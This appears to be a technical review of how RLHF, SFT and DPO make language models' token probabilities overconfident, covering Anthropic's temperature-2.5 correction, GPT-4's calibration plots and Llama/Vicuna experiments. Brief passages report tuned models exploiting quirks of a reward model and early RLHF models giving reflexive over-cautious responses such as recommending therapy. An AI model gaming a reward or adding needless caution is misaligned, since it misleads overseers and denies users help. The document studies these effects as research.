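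Models also judge a single answer in the true/false format, and the pretrained models did much better at this. The 52B model was very well calibrated on true/false versions of the BIG-Bench questions, except near probabilities of 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Results on MMLU were similar. The difficulty with "none of the above" was therefore not due to a general inability to judge answers one at a time.

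A single temperature might not fully correct even the 52B model's overconfidence at probabilities near 0 and 1, because a temperature high enough to do so would make the model underconfident at other probabilities.

The models had more trouble judging their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers to trivia questions, arithmetic problems, story completions, mathematical word problems and programming tasks, then asked the same model whether each answer was true. With a fixed general-purpose prompt, the 52B model gave noticeably higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. In arithmetic, it gave almost every sample a probability above 0.5. With 20 worked examples from the task, calibration became reasonably good. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so much of the information about which answers were right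 must already have been available with the general-purpose prompt.

### How Anthropic trained the tuned model

The team tuned these same pretrained models with an existing Anthropic method, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. Crowdworkers held open-ended text conversations with language models and saw two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which training treated as the worse one.

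A reward model learned from these choices to give each response a score r, with the chance that people prefer response A to response B given by

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

A score difference of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Bai and colleagues found these predictions well calibrated for helpfulness, and slightly underconfident for a model trained on both kinds of conversation. These results measure how well the scores predict crowdworkers' choices, not whether the answers are true.

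Reinforcement learning started from a "context-distilled" model rather than one fine-tuned on demonstrations written by people. To make this model, the researchers placed a prompt full of conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in front of various texts. They recorded the pretrained model's 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities, and trained a model to reproduce those predictions without seeing the prompt. The researchers consider this step much closer to prompting than to ordinary fine-tuning. It was probably less likely to disturb calibration than the usual supervised stage.

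Bai and colleagues then trained the model on about half a million prompts, 137,000 written by crowdworkers and 369,000 by a language model. In most runs, its responses were at most 128 tokens long. The reward was the score minus a penalty of 0.001 times the KL divergence from the starting model. That divergence was typically below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary.

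In the notation of the previous sections, this small penalty means that β is 0.001. For a reward difference of 1, the ideal solution would multiply the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by e¹⁰⁰⁰, making it practically certain. For the ideal solution to have a sharpening power of 2.5, the reward would have to rise by only 0.0015 per unit of log probability and depend on nothing else. Training far more likely stopped well short of the ideal solution. How sharp the model became would then depend mostly on how long the researchers trained it and how fast it learned, and very little on β.

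Bai and colleagues also asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on some of what it could already do. For much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as they would expect while changes to the model are small. They conjectured that RLHF might only be concentrating existing behaviour during this stretch. But concentration in their sense is broader than sharpening, because a model could settle on a favoured subset of its old responses without raising all its probabilities to the same power.

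### One temperature for three evaluations

Kadavath and colleagues found that the tuned model looked very miscalibrated before any adjustment. They weren't surprised, since reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. When they divided the model's logits by 2.5, they found that this same temperature "largely fixes" calibration on three evaluations.

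A temperature of 2.5 is a substantial correction for overconfidence. It lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.76 on a true/false question, and to 0.63 on a four-option question where the other three options share the remaining 0.05 equally.

The experiment was brief, and the paper omits several details that would help to interpret it. Neither the discussion nor the figure's caption names the three evaluations or gives an ECE before or after the correction. The wording implies that some error remained, but not how much or whether it was at high or low confidence. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose 2.5. They may have fitted it on separate questions or tried a few values until the curves looked right. The discussion also doesn't state the size of the tuned model, the number of worked examples in the prompt, or which of the training runs in the original recipe the team followed.

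The use of one temperature for all three evaluations is the best evidence here for sharpening. If tuning had inflated confidence by very different amounts on different tasks, a shared correction would have left at least one curve visibly miscalibrated. The result seems to rule out very large differences between the three tasks, but not moderate ones. Suppose a pretrained model answers three sets of true/false questions with confidence 0.80 and is right 80% of the time. Tuning multiplies the logits by 2 on the first set, 2.5 on the second and 3 on the third, which raises the confidences to 0.94, 0.97 and 0.98. Dividing all the logits by 2.5 brings these to 0.75, 0.80 and 0.84. The errors shrink from between 14 and 18 percentage points to at most 5, and a reader of the curves might well call that largely fixed.

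The pretrained model has no fitted temperature either. Its good calibration suggests a value near 1, in which case nearly all of the 2.5 would come from tuning. The overconfidence at the extremes of the true/false test means the value could be slightly above 1 for some tasks.

The accuracy results of Bai and colleagues are better evidence than the calibration curves on whether tuning changed the model's top answers. Their largest RLHF models did better than the pretrained models on MMLU and most other standard tests when the prompt had no worked examples. With examples, the average scores were about the same. The gain without examples means that tuning changed some of the answers, so it must have done more than sharpen the pretrained model's letter probabilities. The similar scores with examples suggest a fairly harmless explanation, that the tuned models had become better at following the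 question format. However, equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two models gave the same answers. The models in that paper were also pretrained on 400 billion tokens, fewer than half as many as the models in the calibration experiment.

Kadavath and colleagues don't compare the two models question by question or report the log loss before and after rescaling. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether dividing by 2.5 recovered the pretrained model's probabilities or produced calibrated but less informative ones.

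### Gender bias as a second measurement

The team noted a parallel with earlier results on gender bias, where a tuned model behaved much like an untuned one at a lower temperature. The gender bias measurement comes closer to an item-by-item comparison than anything in the calibration experiment.

Bai and colleagues asked models to complete the sentence "For work, the ___ is a ___". They filled the first gap with one of 12 matched pairs of gendered words, such as "mother" and "father", and recorded the probability of each of 76 occupations in the second. For an occupation O, the bias score is the average log ratio of its probability after the female word g_f to its probability after the male word g_m:

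$$B_O = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{(g_f,\,g_m)} \log\frac{P(O \mid g_f)}{P(O \mid g_m)}$$

The overall score is the average absolute value of B_O across the occupations. Dividing the logits by T multiplies the log ratios by about 1/T, apart from a term from renormalizing. A sharpened model should therefore lean the same way as the original on each occupation, but more strongly.

The RLHF models had higher bias scores than the context-distilled models. Their scores were very similar to those of context-distilled models run at a temperature of about 0.6. The two kinds of model had very strongly correlated scores across the 76 occupations, so tuning seems to have kept the pattern of associations and exaggerated it.

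This is decent evidence for something like sharpening on a task that has no right answers and little to do with exams. It is limited because each occupation's score averages over 12 pairs of words, and a strong correlation doesn't establish that every point lies on one line through the origin. The effect is also smaller than in the calibration result. A temperature of 0.6 corresponds to a sharpening power of about 1.7, so undoing the change would take a temperature of about 1.7, compared with 2.5 for calibration. This gap doesn't refute a common temperature, because the two experiments used different pretrained models, possibly different lengths of training, and different baselines (the bias test compared RLHF with a context-distilled model). But the results agree only in direction and shouldn't be treated as two measurements of the same number.

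An earlier version of the bias test failed because, with sentences such as "The CEO was a", the RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to continue with a gendered word. They may have learned a preference against such sentences, which no temperature would undo. The drop could also come from sharpening, which suppresses unlikely words the most. For example, if a word is one thirtieth as likely as the top word, raising the probabilities to the power 1.7 cuts that ratio about tenfold.

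The results of a test on answers from the programming site Stack Overflow have the same two possible explanations. After RLHF, models first trained on Python code predicted the text of the answers less well, but the gap in log probability between popular and unpopular answers grew. Bai and colleagues interpreted the wider gap as evidence that the models had become better at telling good answers from bad. Sharpening alone could produce both effects, because it increases differences in log probability and makes a calibrated predictor worse at predicting text.

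### Longer training and later Claude models

Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. Their result gave them only some hope that calibration can survive certain forms of fine-tuning. They also listed the paper's focus on pretrained models as a limitation and expected RLHF models to be less well calibrated.

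The original training runs give some support to the warning. RLHF narrowed the models' output distributions as training went on, and Bai and colleagues suspected that bias scores rose with model size partly because they had trained the larger models for longer. If so, the right temperature would rise during training, and 2.5 would fit only one stage of one run. If this were the only effect, a longer run would just need a higher temperature.

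Other changes in those runs look less reversible. Earlier in the project, many RLHF models gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever users expressed displeasure. The researchers attributed this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. If such a response was uncommon before tuning and became the most likely one afterwards, it would remain the most likely at any temperature. Tuning could in principle also make a previously unlikely answer letter the most likely one, but conversations about feelings differ greatly from exam questions, and the calibration experiment showed no sign of this.

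The team also split its preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, tuned language models against one, and scored them with both. The two sets of scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Beyond that point, part of the extra reward came from quirks of that reward model rather than from anything people had consistently preferred. There is little reason to expect probabilities that shift in response to such quirks to follow the pretrained model's ranking of the options.

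These results all concern research models from 2022. The abstract of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a much later model, lists tests of honesty, sycophancy, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated, among others, but does not mention the calibration of token probabilities. Because abstracts omit so much, this is weak evidence about what the company measures. Researchers have also studied the confidence that Claude models state in words, but those results can't replace the missing calibration curves for token probabilities. The temperature of 2.5 is best treated as a historical result about one training recipe. It gives little basis for guessing what temperature a current Claude model would need, or whether any single temperature would be enough to calibrate it.

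## The GPT-4 calibration plots

In March 2023, eight months after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI published a similar comparison for GPT-4, then its most capable model. The comparison consists of two sentences and a pair of plots in the limitations section of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, and is probably still the best-known evidence that tuning harms calibration.

The plots use questions from a subset of MMLU. For each question, the researchers took the log probability that the model gave to each of A, B, C and D, then sorted the options from all the questions into bins by probability. The horizontal axis shows the probability, and the vertical axis shows the fraction of options in each bin that were correct. Each question is therefore counted four times, once for its correct option and three times for its wrong ones.

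The pretrained model's bins lie almost exactly on the diagonal, and the ECE printed on the plot is 0.007. The post-trained model's ECE is 0.074. Its bins stay fairly close to the diagonal at probabilities of 10% to 40% but fall well below it between 60% and 90%, which means the model was overconfident about the options it favoured.

The subset probably contained thousands of questions, since chance alone would usually produce an ECE above 0.007 on a few hundred. The post-trained model's ECE of 0.074 is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the formula. The bins cover all four options, which suggests that the ECE does too. But the pretrained GPT-4 scored 86.4% on all of MMLU. If a model with that accuracy gave every top answer a probability of 1, it would be overconfident by 0.136, and its ECE over all four options would be half of that, 0.068, which is still slightly below 0.074.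 So either OpenAI computed the ECE from the top options only, or the post-trained model was less accurate on this subset than the pretrained model was on the whole test. This uncertainty makes it risky to compare 0.074 with an ECE from another paper.

### Accuracy before and after post-training

A fall in accuracy could in principle explain the higher ECE. If GPT-4's confidence in its top answers had stayed the same, its accuracy would have had to fall by about seven percentage points to produce a top-option ECE of 0.074.

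Results in an appendix to the report make such a fall in accuracy unlikely. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of its exam collection, which includes the SAT, the LSAT and many Advanced Placement (AP) tests, on both versions of GPT-4. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. The researchers concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining and that RLHF had little effect on it. Most of the rise in ECE in the second plot therefore presumably came from higher confidence rather than lost knowledge.

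OpenAI doesn't report the two models' accuracy on the MMLU subset, and the exam comparison is an imperfect substitute. In the exams, the models wrote an explanation before choosing a letter, so the scores depend on that reasoning as well as on the probabilities the models would have given the letters without it.

The two models had similar averages but answered some questions differently. On a 60-question chemistry olympiad exam, the score rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, so the post-trained model must have answered at least seven questions differently. On AP Microeconomics, the score fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers sampled each explanation at random.

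The results are clearer on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but RLHF then improved its score substantially. Pure sharpening can't produce such a gain. OpenAI hadn't checked whether TruthfulQA questions appeared in the post-training data, so some of the gain could be memorization, but changing the temperature wouldn't reverse that either. Post-training therefore seems to have done more than sharpen GPT-4's predictions on these questions. It might still have come close to pure sharpening on MMLU, where common misconceptions probably matter less.

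### The curve that sharpening would produce

The table shows roughly what the second plot should look like if post-training had only sharpened a calibrated model. It assumes that post-training raised every probability to the power 2.5, which would match the temperature that Anthropic used. The accuracy at a given probability depends on how the other three options share the remaining probability, so the table gives two extreme cases.

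| Probability after sharpening | Accuracy with one serious rival | Accuracy with three equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

The curve crosses the diagonal at 0.5 when an answer has one plausible alternative, as it would on a true/false test, and at 0.25 when it has three equally plausible alternatives. Real questions include a mixture of these cases, so the crossing should lie between the two values. The errors should be fairly small near the crossing and large at high probabilities, where the bins fall below the diagonal in both cases.

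The published curve has this broad shape. One early reader was puzzled that calibration was much better in the 10–40% range than in the 60–90% range. Plotting all four options together is enough to explain most of that difference, even if post-training treated the two ranges the same way.

However, many other changes would produce a similar curve. For example, tuning could have given the model the same high confidence on questions the pretrained model could answer and on those it guessed, and the plot would not show that this distinction had been lost. The bins also combine the four letters, so a bias towards A could partly offset underconfidence in B, C and D.

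OpenAI did not fit a temperature or report log loss, so there is no way to tell how much of the calibration error a fitted temperature would have removed. Readers can't reliably fit one to the published curve either, because a proper fit needs all four answer probabilities for each question. At a predicted probability of 0.9, for example, an accuracy of 0.71 implies a temperature of 2.5 if one other answer has nearly all the remaining probability, but only about 1.7 if the other three share it equally.

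The report also doesn't say how OpenAI chose the subset or describe the prompts, so some of the difference could come from a prompt format that suited one model better.

"Post-training" also covers more than one stage. GPT-4 went through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and part of the RLHF reward came from what OpenAI calls rule-based reward models. These are GPT-4 classifiers that grade a response against a written rubric, for example to check that the model refuses a dangerous request in the desired style. Two later papers that reprint the plots, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), label them as before and after reinforcement learning, which is narrower than OpenAI's original caption. The plots alone can't establish which stage made calibration worse.

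### Early readings of the figure

The plots show the calibration of GPT-4's token probabilities, and the caption mentions log probabilities. They contain no evidence about how sure GPT-4 would have said it was if asked. Some early readers thought the plots were about this stated confidence. In one online discussion, a commenter assumed that OpenAI had asked GPT-4 a question and then asked how likely its answer was to be right, which made it seem that RLHF had taught the model to exaggerate its confidence to earn more reward. Others replied that "calibration" without further explanation nearly always refers to token probabilities.

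One of the replies attributed the result to a change in what the probabilities represent. A pretrained model's probability for "A" estimates how likely A is to come next. After RLHF, it is how often the model will say A, and the two can differ. Suppose the evidence favours A over B by 80% to 20%, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always says A earns 0.8 on average, while one that says A 80% of the time earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the model towards certainty even if it learns nothing new about the question. Log loss, by contrast, is lowest when the probability of A is exactly 0.8.

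This account seems right about the incentive, and it makes the result much less worrying, but it doesn't settle whether a temperature would restore calibration. The advantage of saying A grows with the probability that A is right, and the reward examples in an earlier section showed that the effect of this kind of reward only resembles sharpening. Fully optimizing the reward would also push every top answer to a probability of 1 and leave the middle of the plot empty. GPT-4's post-training evidently stopped short of that for at least some questions, though OpenAI doesn't say how many options fell in each bin.

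People continued to confuse token probabilities with the probabilities a model states in its answers. In a comment on *Are language models good at making predictions*, a blog post about forecasting, the writer Gwern cited OpenAI's "de-calibration result" when discussing probabilities that GPT-4 had stated as numbers. Gwern observed that these forecasts bunched around 60% and called them mealy-mouthed. The MMLU plot shows nearly the opposite, with the tuned model giving its favoured options too much probability. Tuning could plausibly cause both, but the bunching doesn't follow from the token result.

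*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* also cautions that the plots show calibration on multiple-choice answers, not on text that a model generates freely.

### Token probabilities in later closed models

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable pair of plots for any later model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which several OpenAI researchers co-wrote in 2025, still used the GPT-4 plots to illustrate that pretrained models are often calibrated and post-trained ones may not be. Google and Anthropic don't seem to have released such a comparison for their recent models either. Outsiders would therefore have to run the test themselves, which requires an API (the interface through which programs query a model) that returns token probabilities. Researchers have been able to rescale the probabilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, because its API provides them.

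Token probabilities have since become harder to get from the strongest models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the lack of log probabilities among the changes developers should expect with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In *Using GPT-6*, which covers the wider family, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so these three can presumably still return token probabilities. A calibration curve for them would describe the models answering without reasoning. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model also available through OpenAI's API.

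Even a model that returns token probabilities may return too few to renormalize over A, B, C and D, which requires the probabilities of all four letters. Users who compared several OpenAI models in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could get the log probability of the chosen token, but asking GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives produced a server error. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4.

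Google made log probabilities available for Gemini models, then withdrew them from newer models within about a year. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that developers could see log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. They also worked for the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until Google's servers began to refuse the requests, according to a user's report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. Another user, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told on Google's developer forum that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log probabilities. The exchange predates Gemini 4, so it may not apply to Google's newest models.

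Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's API. According to its 2025 documentation, the interface ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty.

Without token probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer letter. This works badly for very confident models, which matter most here. On a true/false question, telling a probability of 0.999 from one of 0.9999 would take several thousand samples. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would turn these into about 0.97 and 0.99, which a few hundred samples could separate. But GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic's compatible interface caps it at 1. If the model reasons before it answers, the counts combine answers from many different chains of reasoning, so they no longer estimate the probability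 of a letter after one fixed prompt.

A more basic obstacle is that OpenAI never released the pretrained GPT-4 for general use. Outsiders can fit a temperature to a chat model's token probabilities and measure the error that remains, but they also need the pretrained model to find out whether tuning merely sharpened the predictions. Müller and colleagues, who set out to replicate OpenAI's analysis in 2026, compared pretrained and tuned versions of openly available models.

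## Llama, Vicuna and the difference between answer and format uncertainty

By late 2023, several developers had published both the pretrained and tuned versions of their models. He et al. used such pairs to study how tuning makes a model overconfident. They distinguished a model's uncertainty about which answer is right from uncertainty about how to phrase a reply, then ran small training experiments that targeted one or the other.

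### Models, tasks and prompts

The pretrained models were Meta's Llama and Llama 2, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tuned models were Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna. Meta used both SFT and RLHF for Llama-2-Chat. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned the first Llama on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT and did no preference tuning, so any overconfidence in Vicuna has to come from SFT.

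Three of the seven tasks, MMLU, TruthfulQA and LogiQA, had also appeared in Anthropic's tests. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and OpenbookQA covers science facts. The remaining tasks have only two answer options. In CivilComments, the model judges whether an online comment is toxic, and in IMDB, whether a film review is positive.

Each model answered the questions with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with five (five-shot). The prompts used two answer formats. In the format "A", the prompt ended with "Answer:" and the model gave the letter next. In the format "(A)", the prompt ended with "Answer: (", which leaves little to write except a letter. For the second format, the researchers also recorded how likely the model was to produce the opening bracket when the prompt didn't supply it.

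He and colleagues took the probability of the top letter over the whole vocabulary as the model's confidence, without renormalizing over the options. This choice greatly affects the zero-shot results.

### Splitting a probability into format and answer

The analysis writes the probability of a reply y to a question x as a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

F is the format of the reply, such as starting with a letter or with "Let's think step by step". Each reply has exactly one format. The first factor is the probability of this particular reply given its format, and it captures answer uncertainty. The second is the total probability of all replies in that format, and it captures format uncertainty.

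In an earlier example, a model gave B a probability of 0.42 and the four letters together 0.60. The format factor is 0.60, and the answer factor is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Renormalizing over the letters removes the format factor and leaves the answer factor.

Suppose this model is right 70% of the time on such questions. Its raw probability of 0.42 makes it look badly underconfident. If tuning only taught it to reply with a letter, the format factor might rise to 0.99, and the raw probability would become 0.69, which is almost perfectly calibrated. If tuning also raised the answer factor to 0.92, the raw probability would be 0.91, and the model would be overconfident by 0.21. More than half of the total increase of 0.49 would come from the format factor.

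He and colleagues assume that a pretrained model's answer uncertainty is well calibrated, given that it replies with a letter. If so, worked examples should help mainly by showing the model which format to use, and should have little effect on how it divides probability among the letters. Of the models they tested, Llama 2 70B fitted this assumption most consistently.

Later results support the assumption. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested models on MMLU without worked examples and did renormalize over the letters. Llama 2 7B had an ECE of only 0.012, although it answered just 39% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.005, and five worked examples lowered it only to 0.004, so the examples improved calibration very little once the probabilities were renormalized.

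### Results with and without worked examples

The opening bracket in the format "(A)" removed much of the pretrained models' zero-shot underconfidence. With five examples, the pretrained models replied with letters and were well calibrated, and the largest models were the best calibrated.

The tuned models were overconfident in both formats, with and without examples. Averaged over the tasks, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its pretrained counterpart. Examples could change the format of a tuned model's reply but hardly affected its calibration.

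As the models got larger, the difference in accuracy between pretrained and tuned models shrank or reversed, but the difference in calibration remained substantial. A loss of accuracy is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the tuned models' poorer calibration. The five-shot comparison is the more trustworthy of the two, because the worked examples had largely removed uncertainty about format for the pretrained models as well. One of the paper's clearest five-shot examples of overconfidence on MMLU is the 33B Vicuna, so SFT alone can make a model overconfident.

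The zero-shot comparison can hide the effect of tuning. On some tasks, a tuned model had a lower zero-shot ECE than its pretrained counterpart because the pretrained model was so underconfident. On HellaSwag, this advantage could disappear once the prompt included examples.

### Confidence after each stage of training

To separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning, He and colleagues used models from two projects that had released one from each stage. AlpacaFarm applied SFT to the first Llama 7B and then RLHF with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Zephyr applied SFT to the pretrained Mistral 7B and then DPO.

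On zero-shot MMLU questions, the AlpacaFarm model became more confident at both tuning stages. Mistral's confidence did not change during SFT but rose sharply during DPO. The SFT version of Mistral was the only tuned model in the study that kept its pretrained model's calibration. The probability of the opening bracket also changed at every stage, by varying amounts.

Both projects found that preference tuning raised confidence, but their results for SFT differ. They used different pretrained models, data and training methods, so the results don't show why. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports many more high-confidence errors after the DPO stage of Zephyr, this time on open-ended questions, but some of its tables conflict with one another.

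*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data from seven tasks. SFT produced an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy but left AUROC at 0.809, and DPO followed a similar pattern. Qwen3's original training had ended with reinforcement learning, so SFT here seems to have repaired a model that was already miscalibrated. The training data covered the same tasks as the tests, so the result doesn't establish that SFT on general conversations would calibrate a model on exam questions it hadn't trained on.

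### Six small training experiments

To find out what kind of training causes overconfidence, He and colleagues tuned Llama 7B on a very simple multiple-choice task. Each question named an English word, and the model had to pick the corresponding option. Before training, the model got 70% of these questions right. The researchers trained it for 500 steps with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They then measured its calibration on MMLU, which has almost nothing in common with the training task.

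Three of the experiments used SFT and differed only in which tokens counted towards the loss. The other three used DPO and varied how the preferred reply differed from the rejected one. The preferred format was "(A)" and the unwanted format was "It's (A)".

| Experiment | What the training targeted | Accuracy on the word task | Confidence on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT-Format | The opening bracket | 63% | Close to the five-shot pretrained model |
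| SFT-Choice | The letter | 100% | Overconfident |
| SFT-Mixed | Both | 100% | Overconfident |
| DPO-Format | Same letter, different format | 96% | Close to the five-shot pretrained model |
| DPO-Choice | Same format, different letter | 100% | Most overconfident |
| DPO-Mixed | Different letter and format | Nearly 100% | Overconfident |

Both format experiments made the model more likely to reply with a bracketed letter and left its accuracy and calibration on MMLU close to those of the pretrained model with five examples. Every experiment that trained the choice of letter made the model overconfident on MMLU.

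This probably happened because the word task is too easy. A model that gets every question right should be certain, and both the SFT and DPO losses keep falling as the probability of the right letter approaches 1. The model then seems to have carried this certainty over to MMLU, where it was often wrong. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so this loss evidently doesn't ensure calibration on questions unlike those in the training data.

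DPO-Format does not completely isolate the effect of format. Its loss compares the probability of "(A)" with that of "It's (A)", and the former includes the probability of the letter A after an opening bracket. Training could therefore also have raised the probability of the right letter, which would explain why accuracy on the word task rose to 96%. If so, a model can learn to choose better answers on one task without becoming overconfident on another. SFT-Format taught the model nothing about the answers, and the researchers think its accuracy fell because training did not push the new LoRA weights towards any particular letter.

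In the first version of their abstract, He and colleagues attributed overconfidence to tuning that failed to keep answer and format uncertainty apart. They later revised it to name the change in answer uncertainty as one of the causes. The revised wording fits the experiments better. SFT-Choice trained only the answer letter and still caused overconfidence, so overconfidence doesn't require mixing the two kinds of uncertainty.

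The experiments cover one fairly weak 7B model and one artificial task. Format and content are harder to separate in ordinary preference data, and He and colleagues describe their schemes as only a proof of concept. Still, the experiments provide good causal evidence that training a model on answers can raise its confidence about subjects the training did not cover.

### One temperature for all tasks, or one for each

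He and colleagues then tried to correct the calibration of Llama-2-Chat 70B. They compared several methods, assuming that a user would have only five labelled examples per task. One method used a constant temperature of 2.5, as Anthropic had done with its own model. Another was ordinary temperature scaling, which fits the temperature T to the correct answers for the five examples.

Their own method also fits one temperature per task, but it matches the tuned model to the pretrained Llama 2 70B. They put the five examples in all 120 possible orders and used the last question in each, so the pretrained model always had four worked examples before the question. Luo and colleagues later also matched a tuned model to a pretrained one, for questions on which the two models agree.

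Five labels are too few for ordinary temperature scaling. If a model is right 70% of the time, it has a 17% chance of getting all five questions right. The log loss is then lowest as T approaches zero, which makes the model completely certain. A run of wrong answers pushes T far too high. The pretrained model gives a probability for every option on each question, which is much more informative than a single right answer.

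Matching the pretrained model was the only method that improved calibration on all seven tasks. A constant temperature of 2.5 was a strong baseline even though nobody had fitted it to this model. On some tasks, such as OpenbookQA, the temperature fitted to five labels gave worse calibration than no correction.

The paper also gives the ECE for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. Averaging these figures with equal weight for each subject gives the following.

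| Correction | Average ECE | Subjects made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | – |
| T fitted to five labels | 0.150 | 23 of 57 |
| T = 2.5 | 0.112 | 15 of 57 |
| T matched to the pretrained model | 0.096 | 8 of 57 |

Much of the remaining 0.096 could be chance, because an average subject has only about 250 questions, or 25 per bin.

The constant temperature helped most where the tuned model had been most overconfident. It cut the ECE from 0.313 to 0.077 in professional law but raised it from 0.072 to 0.235 in jurisprudence. A difference that large is hard to explain by chance, so a single temperature does not seem to suit even two subjects this similar.

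The temperatures matched to the pretrained model differed just as widely between tasks:

| Task | Matched T |
|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 1.25 |
| HellaSwag | 1.29 |
| IMDB | 1.33 |
| MMLU | 2.27 |
| LogiQA | 2.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.05 |
| CivilComments | 3.62 |

If tuning had raised all of the pretrained model's probabilities to the same power, these temperatures should have been equal, but they range from 1.25 to 3.62. On a question with two options, a power of 1.25 would raise a confidence of 0.70 to 0.74, while a power of 3.62 would raise it to 0.96. These temperatures are more direct evidence than temperatures fitted to right answers, because any miscalibration in the pretrained model is part of the target they were fitted to and can't produce the differences between them.

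The individual values are uncertain because each is based on five questions (five per subject for MMLU), and disagreements between the two models can push the fitted T too high. But sampling error would have to be very large to produce a nearly threefold range from one common temperature, so the results are fairly strong evidence against uniform sharpening of the whole model.

These results are compatible with sharpening by a different amount on each task. He et al. did not report the log loss after rescaling, so tuning could also have made the confidences less informative without the reported results showing it. The small experiments are also ambiguous. Practice on the word task can't have taught the model any law or chemistry, so the extra confidence on MMLU looks much like sharpening. But training on the choice of letter also seems to have raised MMLU accuracy somewhat, which means it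 changed some answers.

### How much of the damage comes from the prompt

Pretrained models usually do best with a few worked examples in plain text, while chat models are normally used without examples and through a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Testing each kind of model in its usual setting therefore changes the training, the examples and the layout at once.

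The choice of confidence measure can reverse the result. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) compared pretrained and tuned models from six families, with no worked examples in the prompt. When they scored the text of each option instead of its letter, tuning lowered the ECE in some cases, including OLMo 7B on HellaSwag and Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU. When they used the letters and an error measure that covers every option, tuning made calibration worse for every model on every task. Tuning therefore consistently harms calibration in the setting that most of the experiments here use, but reading the probabilities differently can hide the harm.

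In an appendix, He et al. tested the effect of the layout by rewriting the MMLU questions as conversations. In this layout, without examples, the tuned models were underconfident in the format "A" and overconfident in the format "(A)". Adding examples improved their calibration, much as it does for pretrained models, which qualifies the paper's main finding that examples don't help tuned models. However, their calibration only reached the level they had already achieved with plain prompts, and they were still overconfident.

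Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separate the effects of training and prompt layout more cleanly in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six pairs of models on MMLU, giving the pretrained and tuned models the same plain prompt, then tested the tuned models again with their chat templates. None of the prompts contained worked examples. The ECE in the table covers all four options.

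| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, training added 0.131 to the ECE and the template added another 0.027, so the template accounts for about a sixth of the total increase. This share varies a great deal between models. For the two Llama models, the template raised the ECE about as much as training did, while for Qwen3 4B it made almost no difference.

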